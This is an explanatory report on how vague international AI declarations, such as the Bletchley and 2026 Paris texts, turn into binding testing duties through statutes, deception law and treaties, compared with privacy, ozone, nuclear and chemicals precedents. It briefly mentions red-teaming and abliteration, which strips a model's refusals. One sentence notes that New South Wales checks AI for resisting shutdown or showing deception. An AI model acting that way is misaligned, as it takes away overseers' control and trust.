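# How vague international AI declarations become, or fail to become, binding safety obligations

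## What are the international AI declarations, and why are they not binding?

International AI declarations are written statements in which governments, companies or both set out how they think people should develop and use artificial intelligence and what they intend to do about it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted an early and influential set of AI principles in 2019. Declarations became more frequent after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. A series of AI summits began days later at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each produced a declaration or pledges. Two more texts followed in the autumn of 2026. Courts cannot enforce any of these texts against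 their signatories.

Many of the promises in the declarations are broad, such as that AI should respect human rights or benefit everyone. The promise that somebody will test frontier models for dangerous capabilities is narrower, so it is easier to follow from text to text. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, though each law that uses the idea defines it differently. The testing promise is now a statutory duty in some places, some companies act on it without any law requiring them to, and elsewhere it has lapsed.

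### What testing a frontier model involves

"Testing" covers several activities, and signatories can promise one without the others. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks that stand in for something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated company network or finding the mistake in a virologist's laboratory protocol, and score how far it gets. They let it use tools and try many times, because cursory testing makes a model look weaker than it is. Success shows that the model has the ability, but even with these measures it may fail only because the testers did not find the right approach.

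Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, tests a model's safeguards. Testers act as attackers and try to get the model to give help it should refuse. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), anyone can alter them, so testers may also try abliteration, an edit that removes the model's tendency to refuse.

How much an outside evaluator can learn depends on access. An evaluator with only the public chat interface mostly finds out how good the safeguards are, while one with several weeks and a copy of the model without safeguards can find out what the model can do.

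Someone then has to act on the test results. Many large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they test for severe risks and what they do about the findings. These frameworks usually center on a risk threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Without a threshold, a test provides information but does not require any action. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model is released or used, matters most here because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

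### The main texts

Governments signed the two newest texts in the autumn of 2026. In September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day.

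| Date | Text | Signatories | On testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | More than 40 countries | AI systems should be robust, secure and safe; no promise to test before release |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7 governments and the EU, addressing developers | Developers should use internal and independent outside testing, such as red-teaming, before and after release |
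| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Frontier developers have a special responsibility for safety, including through testing; governments will work on evaluation tools |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies at launch | Companies will assess severe risks before release, set thresholds, and hold back a model whose risks they cannot keep below them |
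| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries and the EU, without the US or UK | No promise to test |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No promise to test; support for voluntary measures led by industry |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Companies should adopt mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access |
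| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Signatories will build a common evaluation framework; developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |

Two different texts are named after Paris. The February 2025 statement came out of a large summit and hardly touches on frontier risks, while the November 2026 declaration came from a much smaller group and is mostly about them. The French presidency (the Élysée) uses another name for the declaration in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and some press coverage uses that name too.

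More countries have joined the Call for Control since its launch because it was left open to new signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch, and the Turkish-language Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September. Neither the United States nor China was among them, and neither signed in Paris in November, although most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The Paris list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta.

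In this small set, the texts with the most signatures contain the least about testing. The Bletchley Declaration is a partial exception. The United States and China both signed it, and it includes a sentence on safety tests, but that sentence places responsibility on developers and does not define the tests.

LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences on UK-US relations, drafted them after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland.

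### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers call such texts soft law: written commitments or standards of conduct that no court or regulator can enforce as law. Hard law consists of treaties, statutes and regulations that create enforceable legal duties. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, classes the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code as soft law and notes that compliance rests on reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance. A signatory that ignores them may be embarrassed, but it faces no penalty. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the UK research programme K4DD, makes the same point and adds that the lack of a built-in penalty makes non-binding arrangements easier to join.

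Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that scholars had used the concept of soft law for years without agreeing on a definition. Some writers ask only whether a text is binding. Others place texts on a scale from full treaties to purely political arrangements, and a third group looks at whether the rules change behaviour, as Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*. A treaty that binds its parties to do something hopelessly vague is partly soft on the scale view, but if the only question is whether it binds, it is hard law that is badly drafted or deliberately empty. The eight texts in the table are soft on either view, but a scale is more useful for comparing the laws that followed, which vary in hardness.

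### Obligation, precision and delegation

The best-known scale comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which compares international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the power the parties give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately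 precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding.

An invented clause shows what each dimension changes. Suppose a declaration contains this sentence:

> Developers should test advanced models for serious risks, as appropriate.

To harden it on obligation alone, a drafter puts it into a treaty or statute and changes the verb:

> Developers shall test advanced models for serious risks.

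Now there is a legal duty, but nobody can tell from the words which models it covers, what counts as a test, or when the test is due. Hardening the original on precision alone gives something quite different:

> At least 30 days before releasing a model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, developers should measure whether it helps untrained people make a biological weapon, and should publish the result.

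A developer that skips this test still breaks no law. Anyone can see that it skipped it, though, which is hardly possible with the first version. Delegation changes neither the verb nor the vagueness:

> Developers should test advanced models for serious risks, as appropriate. A panel of experts appointed by the signatories decides what testing is appropriate in each case and whether the developer has done it.

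Here the developer no longer makes the final decision about what its own promise means. A strong statute would normally combine the word "shall", a defined test and a regulator that can inspect and fine developers.

The dimensions also interact, and the interaction between vagueness and delegation matters most for AI. National law contains many loose standards, such as "due care", which work because courts give them a fairly definite meaning by applying them to case after case. Abbott and colleagues point out that most international arrangements have no such court. Under those arrangements, actors usually interpret for themselves the vague norms meant to govern their conduct. None of the eight AI texts names a body that can rule on whether a signatory has kept its word, so in practice the developer or government concerned decides what "as appropriate" means.

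A precise rule can change behavior less than a vague one. A driver who normally goes 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a speed limit of 55, and an exact testing rule can likewise require less than a cautious developer already does.

Abbott and colleagues sorted real arrangements into eight rows from hardest to softest, giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They put the G7 in the bottom row, with spheres of influence and the balance of power, but they were classifying the G7 as it stood in 2000 and warned against reading the rows as a strict ranking. The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions for developers, so it arguably belongs a little higher, near the non-binding texts with more exact content. The case for placing the Seoul commitments there is stronger, because the companies accepted a deadline for publishing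 their safety frameworks.

### How drafters show that a text does not bind

States need to signal when an agreement is not meant to be legally binding. Abbott and colleagues note that, in practice, lawyers otherwise assume a significant agreement between states is binding. According to a US State Department memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent as reflected in its language. Its title does not settle the question. Current US regulations, available in the eCFR, apply the same test. A document counts as an international agreement only if the parties intended it to be legally binding, so a purely political or personal commitment does not qualify.

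A document's wording helps show whether its signatories intended it to be binding. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advised negotiators who want a purely political text to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. It also recommended against "will", which can leave the intention unclear. The signatories should be called "participants", not "Parties", and the document should "come into operation", not "enter into force". Calling a document a memorandum of understanding does not make it non-binding, because such memoranda can be either. The British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came three days after the Paris Declaration, signals that it is non-binding by using "Statement of intent" in its title.

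Procedure also distinguishes treaties from the AI declarations. States typically sign and ratify a treaty before it enters into force, and they register it with the United Nations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an international agreement enters into force for the United States only after the country has met the relevant requirements of domestic and international law and the President has ratified it or otherwise formally consented to be bound. The AI declarations have no such steps after leaders sign them.

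Lawyers are still working out how much weight to give each sign that separates treaties from non-binding agreements. In 2025, members of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, discussed how best to handle these signs, according to the UN's record of the discussion. In June 2026, Fife presented five draft conclusions on the subject that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted (*Non-legally binding international agreements*, 2026).

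The Paris Declaration is a good test of these signs because some of its verbs suggest a binding agreement. Its signatories "commit" throughout, and they "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, though the State Department's lawyers would have removed "agree" from a non-binding text. But the declaration has no provisions for ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. Half of its signatories are companies, and under US regulations only states, state agencies and intergovernmental organisations can be parties to an international agreement.

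Hedges reduce what a promise requires, whether or not it is legally binding. In Paris, developers promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under a literal reading, a developer whose existing practice is to admit no outside evaluator could keep that promise without changing anything. The next sentence, on mechanisms for shutting models down, omits "as appropriate" and is limited only to operations within the developer's control. Binding texts can contain similar qualifiers. The UN climate convention, for example, is a binding treaty that lets each country take its own priorities and circumstances into account. But extreme vagueness can also affect legal status. The State Department's manual, which Abbott and colleagues cite,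 treats very general terms with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that the parties did not mean to be bound.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris text lacks teeth. That is accurate for the declaration on its own, but one clause refers to rules outside it. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised. A regulator can enforce those standards only where national law includes them, and it can do so with or without the declaration.

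## How does a non-binding text become a legal duty?

No one can enforce the content of a declaration until a body with legal power takes it up. That body can be a legislature, a regulator, a government purchasing office or a consumer-protection agency applying a law much older than modern AI. There are seven main routes.

| Route | Who acts | What makes the duty enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Copying into law | A legislature puts the wording into a statute | The penalties in that statute |
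| Framework law | A legislature requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | The state can penalise a developer that departs from its own document |
| Recognised code or standard | A regulator accepts adherence as evidence of compliance | The duty in the underlying statute |
| Public body | A government creates a body to carry out the promise, and later law gives it powers | The body's power to demand access, order changes or impose fines |
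| Deception law | A consumer or securities regulator, or sometimes a private plaintiff, acts on a broken public promise | Existing law against misleading consumers or investors |
| Procurement or contract | A buyer makes the promise a condition of purchase | Contract law, and the threat of losing the sale |
| Treaty | States negotiate and ratify a binding text | International law for states, and domestic law for companies |

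### Statutes, codes and public bodies

A legislature that copies from a declaration may copy only its vocabulary. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, follows the OECD's definition of an AI system (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A definition settles which systems a law covers, but it does not require developers to test them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK and Japan. It found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, of which six were in binding law. Only two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Most of the 136 provisions also leave out the threshold, the benchmark and what would count as failing.

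Under a framework law such as California's, the company writes much of the rule and the state enforces it. Exact promises become exact duties, so a developer has a reason to write loosely unless the statute prescribes what the framework must contain. The developer can also revise the framework later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts such unilateral revision among the weaknesses of the frontier companies' voluntary commitments, and a framework law has the same weakness unless it restricts changes. Companies can also keep more than one document. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" next to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework it first published in 2023.

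A code stays voluntary even when a regulator recognises it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) quotes the European Commission as saying that companies may decline a code on labelling AI-generated content, but that the transparency requirements behind it are legal obligations. A company that signs gets an accepted way to show that it complies, and one that refuses has to show it by other means. European codes and standards for frontier models work similarly. Courts can also use soft law without waiting for a regulator because, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out, a judge can read it as evidence of due care. A developer facing a negligence claim might then have to explain why it skipped a test that its competitors had all promised to run.

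Governments have mostly set up public bodies without giving them the power to act. Schwab and colleagues counted 23 provisions that create institutes, test programmes or similar machinery but impose no obligations. Eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have an evaluation body, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

### Contracts and treaties

Gutierrez (2022) argued in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* that governments can use their position as large software buyers to encourage responsible AI. Japan does this through check sheets for generative AI, which Schwab and colleagues describe. The sheets require testing, with verification before release and again after a major model update. They bind only companies that sell to the government, so a developer can avoid them by forgoing the contract. New South Wales instead requires its own agencies to assess the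 AI they use, including whether a system can resist shutdown or shows signs of deception.

Treaties create the most formal kind of duty, but they are slow, and a company usually owes nothing under one until its own country legislates. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, eighteen countries and the EU had signed, but the convention was still not binding, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). Pasqua traces the convention's content to several years of non-binding preparatory work, including consultations and a report on possible elements of a legal framework. Copying principles from one international text to another does not always make them binding. The G20, a forum of the largest economies, based its AI principles on the OECD's, and both sets remain non-binding.

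### When a broken promise counts as deception

Deception law already covers what companies tell the public about their products, so it can apply to their promises about AI without a new statute. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive acts or practices. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled. It presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. Its examples of deceptive practices include failing to perform promised services.

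The FTC built much of its privacy enforcement on broken promises. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, studied 154 privacy complaints and found that 87 clearly relied on deception. In one of them, the drug company Eli Lilly had accidentally disclosed personal information from users of its Prozac website in an email to 669 people. The FTC faulted Eli Lilly for poor training, weak supervision of an inexperienced employee and failure to test the email program first, and alleged that the company had violated some of its own written policies. It did not treat the leak alone as the broken promise. A promise to test a model is also a promise about procedure, so it fits this pattern better than a promise that the model will be safe.

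Seven AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could enforce some of them immediately, including the promise of internal and external testing. Some of the companies had repeated the commitments on their own websites, which makes it harder to argue that they were speaking only to the government. As precedents, the firm cited cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary transatlantic data-protection schemes. The FTC later warned firms selling access to AI models that they must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as MediaPost reported in *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

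Suppose a developer states on its website that, before release, outside experts test whether each new model can help users with biological weapons, and it then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The claim is express and false, and a reasonable reader would take it literally. The developer's best defence would be that the claim was not material. It could argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, since the danger from a biological weapon falls mostly on others. The FTC's presumption that express claims are material would count against that argument, and a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might well care about the testing.

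Now suppose the website says only that the company is "committed to testing advanced models for serious risks, as appropriate". Almost any test would arguably satisfy that sentence, so the FTC would have trouble showing that it was false. The agency also generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinion. But vagueness is not a complete defence, because a seller is liable if reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one reading is false. The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim leaves, so small qualifications may not protect the seller, whereas an international declaration leaves the company to interpret the text itself.

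A regulator would have to do a lot of interpretation to enforce the 2023 White House commitments, because the text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. To score the 16 companies that eventually signed, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, one of which is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The average score was 54 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights from theft. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. The FTC can demand internal records, as it did when it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but records help only if the promise is definite enough to compare them with. The first version of the commitments also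 covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, so a company could release an equally powerful model without testing it and still comply.

The FTC's AI cases have involved claims that are easier to challenge. In comments on a proposed FTC policy statement, Sayyed (2026) lists actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado over claims about how well their products worked, and says that express, falsifiable claims fit deception law. Workado, for example, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and settled allegations that it had misrepresented the tool's performance (Holland & Knight, 2025). None of the four cases concerned a promise to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The proposed statement, from July 2026, is about the accuracy of AI answers. The International Center for Law & Economics doubted that the statement would give the FTC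 much to enforce and, after reviewing what the major providers had told the public, concluded that the agency might lack a viable deception case.

A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company issued a substantially different version, arguing that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it slowed down alone (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The FTC has treated retroactive changes to privacy policies as unfair because people had provided their data under the old terms. A developer that announces a weaker testing policy before its next release is in a better legal position, since nobody has yet bought that model.

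Even a successful case may produce little punishment. For a first violation, the FTC typically obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks it. State authorities have nearly identical powers under their own consumer laws. Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices that cause substantial injury, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) explains that a practice can be unfair without a misleading statement. None of these laws would let the FTC enforce a government's summit promises.

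Securities law applies a similar idea to investors, who can sue over materially misleading statements. It also encourages companies to hedge their statements. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, had warned that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. An investor who bought shares after reading such a filing would have little basis to claim that Anthropic had promised to slow down alone.

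### Telling influence from coincidence

A law can resemble a declaration without having been influenced by it. The best evidence of influence is an explicit citation, which shows that the drafters knew the declaration and wanted to connect the law to it, though a preamble can cite a declaration that changed none of the law's articles. The next best evidence is shared wording, if the phrase is long or unusual enough that two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. A phrase as common in AI policy as "safe, secure and trustworthy" is very weak evidence.

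Testimony and drafting records can reveal influence that left no trace in the wording. They rank lower because people forget, credit others out of politeness and claim credit for themselves. Accounts from outside observers are less direct still. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's AI bill was closely modelled on the EU Act, which is a good reason to compare the two texts, but the comparison still has to be done. The weakest evidence is that a declaration came before a law, because many other earlier events could also have influenced the law.

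Pasqua argues that the EU AI Act's rules on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights go back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Pasqua infers this from the similarity of the texts and the order in which they appeared, but the Act's preamble is better evidence because it refers to the guidelines by name. Missing wording can also be evidence. Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions had adopted the Act's category of high-risk systems, but none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Any influence the Act had on those jurisdictions therefore seems to have had little to do with frontier models specifically.

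It is particularly hard to show that the testing promise led to a statute, because both may draw on the same earlier sources. The White House commitments included testing for biological and cyber risks in July 2023, three months before the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration. Anthropic published its safety framework that September, eight months before companies in Seoul promised to write such frameworks. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the company's acknowledgement that an earlier framework from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models, "inspired our approach". A statute that requires risk thresholds could therefore be based on the Seoul commitments, company practice or the ARC Evals framework. Anthropic reports "considerable overlap" among the voluntary frameworks it has joined, so a general similarity cannot identify the statute's source,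 though a detail found in only one of the possible sources might.

The common source may even lie outside AI policy. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues identify this as ordinary supplier risk management, which banks already practised, although it resembles the G7 code's call for independent testing.

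Even if a declaration is linked to a later rule, the rule might have been adopted anyway. It helps to check whether a draft existed before the declaration, whether it changed afterwards, and whether countries that never signed adopted the same rule. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, so the summits cannot explain why the EU has an AI statute, though they could explain a clause that negotiators added late. A legislature that has already decided to require testing may also cite a declaration for convenience, so even a citation, the best kind of evidence, does not prove that the declaration made a difference.

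## What became of vague declarations in other fields?

Most AI declarations are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. Forests, privacy, the ozone layer, nuclear accidents and trade in chemicals have longer records. In each of these fields, governments first agreed on a text with few precise commitments. A binding rule followed in four of the five, after 20 months to 15 years, but there is still no treaty on forests.

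### Privacy guidelines and European data protection law

According to the OECD's *Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*, adopted in September 1980, countries could build the principles into existing laws or base new laws on them. The wording is loose. There should be "limits to the collection of personal data", and organisations should obtain the data with the person's knowledge or consent "where appropriate" and protect it with "reasonable security safeguards".

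Some of this loose wording was a way to avoid settling disagreements. European members wanted language close to earlier Council of Europe resolutions, while the United States wanted to balance privacy against the free flow of information. The final text endorses both values. It also lets each country decide whether to cover only automated records and whether sensitive data needs extra protection.

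Countries outside Europe copied the guidelines most clearly. In *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011), a review of its own guidelines, the OECD reports that Australia based the 11 principles in its 1988 Privacy Act directly on them. In Canada, a committee of companies, officials, unions and civil society groups used the guidelines as the starting point for a voluntary code. A statute in force since 2001 requires organisations to comply with that code.

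The link to European law is weaker. Floridi writes in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that decades of non-binding frameworks clearly influenced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He uses data protection as an example of "iterative soft law", which moves step by step towards a binding instrument. But the OECD itself describes its guidelines' influence on the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, as "less clear". More than a third of the OECD's 24 member countries already had national privacy laws by 1980, so the guidelines and the directive could resemble each other because both drew on those laws.

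In the directive's preamble, the European Union states that the directive's principles "give substance to and amplify" those of a different text, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, known as Convention 108. The convention was a binding treaty, which the Council of Europe had adopted in the same month as the OECD adopted its guidelines. European rules therefore moved from national laws to a treaty and then to a directive, alongside the OECD guidelines.

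Economic concerns triggered the European data protection directive. The European Parliament had called for one since 1975, but the European Commission preferred to wait for Convention 108 and then urge countries to ratify it, as *Directive 95/46/EC* (2019) recounts. Many were slow to ratify, including Belgium, which signed in 1982 and ratified in 1993. Meanwhile the Commission had set 1992 as the deadline for completing the single European market, and conflicting national privacy rules threatened to obstruct it. National data protection agencies added to the pressure because some could block data transfers abroad. The Commission proposed a directive in July 1990, and its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive* (1992) presented the directive as a way to help data move freely by protecting individuals well. A minority of governments then held it up for more than two years.

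The EU's Data Protection Directive came in 1995, 15 years after the OECD's privacy guidelines. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The vague text also left countries free to pass conflicting laws. Australia, New Zealand and Canada generally let personal data leave the country, while Japan and Korea prohibited transfers without consent. Half the purpose of the OECD guidelines was to keep privacy laws from obstructing data flows, but the OECD concedes that they did more to spread such laws than to prevent the obstruction. Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe this as a common pattern, in which negotiators use vague language to reach a compromise, countries implement it differently, and the conflicts create a need for more international rules.

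### The ozone layer

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a treaty, so it was not strictly soft law, but it demanded very little. Under *Article 2*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the parties must take "appropriate measures" and cooperate on research "in accordance with the means at their disposal". The convention does not limit any chemical.

Governments adopted the convention in March 1985, after failing to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol propellants that destroy ozone. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosols, as several of them had already done. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which its own producers could accept because they had room under it. The conference passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue the negotiations and call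 another conference, in 1987 if possible, to adopt a protocol.

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two and a half years after the convention. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent and, by the end of the 1990s, 50 percent. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join. Later amendments turned the cuts into a complete phase-out.

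The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but scientists had not yet established its cause when negotiators met in Montreal. Industry's position had also changed by then, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had come out in favour of international limits in 1986.

The Vienna Convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985). That was a year after the protocol was adopted, so the convention's own duties cannot explain the cuts. The Vienna conference helped mainly by setting up a process. The convention has an article on how to adopt protocols, and under UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985), UNEP served as secretariat until the parties first met. Together with the 1987 target date, this gave negotiators a forum for considering the new evidence.

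### Nuclear accidents

In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents countries should report to one another and what information they should share. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a nuclear power plant in Sweden had detected the fallout.

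Government experts used the guidelines to draft a treaty in about four weeks that summer. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion and about 20 months after the guidelines. It entered into force a month later.

The convention requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident's nature, time and exact location. The duty applies if radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the country that had the accident makes the first judgement. Countries don't have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

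Chernobyl quickly led to a duty to report accidents, but a treaty on preventing them took eight years. That treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, contains the closest nuclear parallel to pre-deployment AI testing. Its parties must take "appropriate steps" to ensure that comprehensive safety assessments are carried out before a plant is built and before it starts operating. The convention has no detailed technical standards and no penalties. Countries report on their own performance, and other parties review the reports.

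### Trade in chemicals

In 1987 UNEP's governing council adopted the London Guidelines, which asked countries to tell importers about chemicals they had banned or severely restricted at home. The guidelines were voluntary and at first covered only the sharing of information. In 1989 UNEP added a procedure called prior informed consent, which it ran with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. An importing country received a document on a chemical's dangers and said whether it would accept shipments. Exporting countries were supposed to make sure their companies respected the answer.

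The procedure became binding in stages, starting in 1992, when the European Community made it mandatory for its own exporters. At the Rio Earth Summit that year, governments set 2000 as a target for full participation and mentioned binding instruments as one possible way to reach it. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, 11 years after the guidelines, and it entered into force in 2004. Negotiators had a working procedure with known problems, and much of their task was to write it into law. No single disaster triggered the convention.

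The Rotterdam Convention has precise rules, but they still allow a single country to veto the listing of a chemical. The parties add chemicals to the list by consensus, and a handful of countries have repeatedly blocked chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, since 2006.

### Forests

Several industrial countries wanted the Rio summit to produce a forest treaty. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that it would restrict how they used their land while rich countries, which had already cleared much of their own forest, paid little. The summit instead adopted the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding authoritative statement". They affirm states' "sovereign and inalienable right" to use and develop their forests, and call for conservation in general terms.

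Governments then discussed forests in a UN panel from 1995, a UN forum from 1997 and a permanent UN Forum on Forests from 2000. These talks led to another text, the "Non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests", which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2007. Thirty-four years after Rio there is still no general forest treaty. Binding rules have come from importing countries instead. In 2023 the EU adopted a regulation that bans the sale of beef, soy, palm oil, wood and some other goods produced on recently deforested land.

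### What might explain the outcomes

| Case | Time to binding rule | Triggering event | Measurable quantity | Few producers | Dominant regulator | Text ready to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy in Europe | 15 years | Single-market deadline | No | No | European Community | Convention 108 and national laws |
| Ozone | 30 months | Antarctic ozone loss | Tonnes of CFCs | Yes | Partly, the US | Rival drafts from before Vienna |
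| Nuclear accidents | 20 months | Chernobyl | Radiation, but no set threshold | A few dozen countries with reactors | No | IAEA guidelines |
| Chemicals | 11 years | None | No, but a list of named chemicals | No | Partly, European Community | A working voluntary procedure |
| Forests | No treaty after 34 years | None | Area of forest | No | No | No agreed draft |

Five cases are too few to establish what makes vague declarations binding, but they count against some simple explanations. European privacy rules became binding without a measurable quantity like tonnes of CFCs, so one isn't necessary. Nor is one sufficient, since governments can measure forest area by satellite but still haven't agreed on a forest treaty. The chemicals case shows that a disaster isn't necessary either, though the two fastest cases both followed an alarming event.

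All four fields that got binding rules had some text to start from. This may be partly a result of agreement, since countries close to a deal are more likely to have produced a usable draft. But having a text does help explain why the nuclear talks moved quickly. Chernobyl made governments willing to act, and the guidelines gave them a starting point for deciding what a report should contain.

Floridi draws three conditions for moving from soft to hard law from the history of data protection: a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined domain. He considers them mostly missing for AI. The first two fit the European privacy case, if a market deadline counts as a triggering event. The third fits less well, since privacy law applies to almost every organisation that keeps records about people. The early notification convention had no dominant regulator, so the conditions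 are not a general rule.

The closest similarity between frontier AI and the ozone case is the small number of producers. But a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas the computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Floridi argues that AI is not a single pollutant, commodity or weapons system, and is hard to define in the way traditional regulation requires. That objection is weaker against a duty to test frontier models, because the duty covers only a small part of AI. Floridi accepts that rival powers could reach narrow agreements on catastrophic risks more easily than an overall framework.

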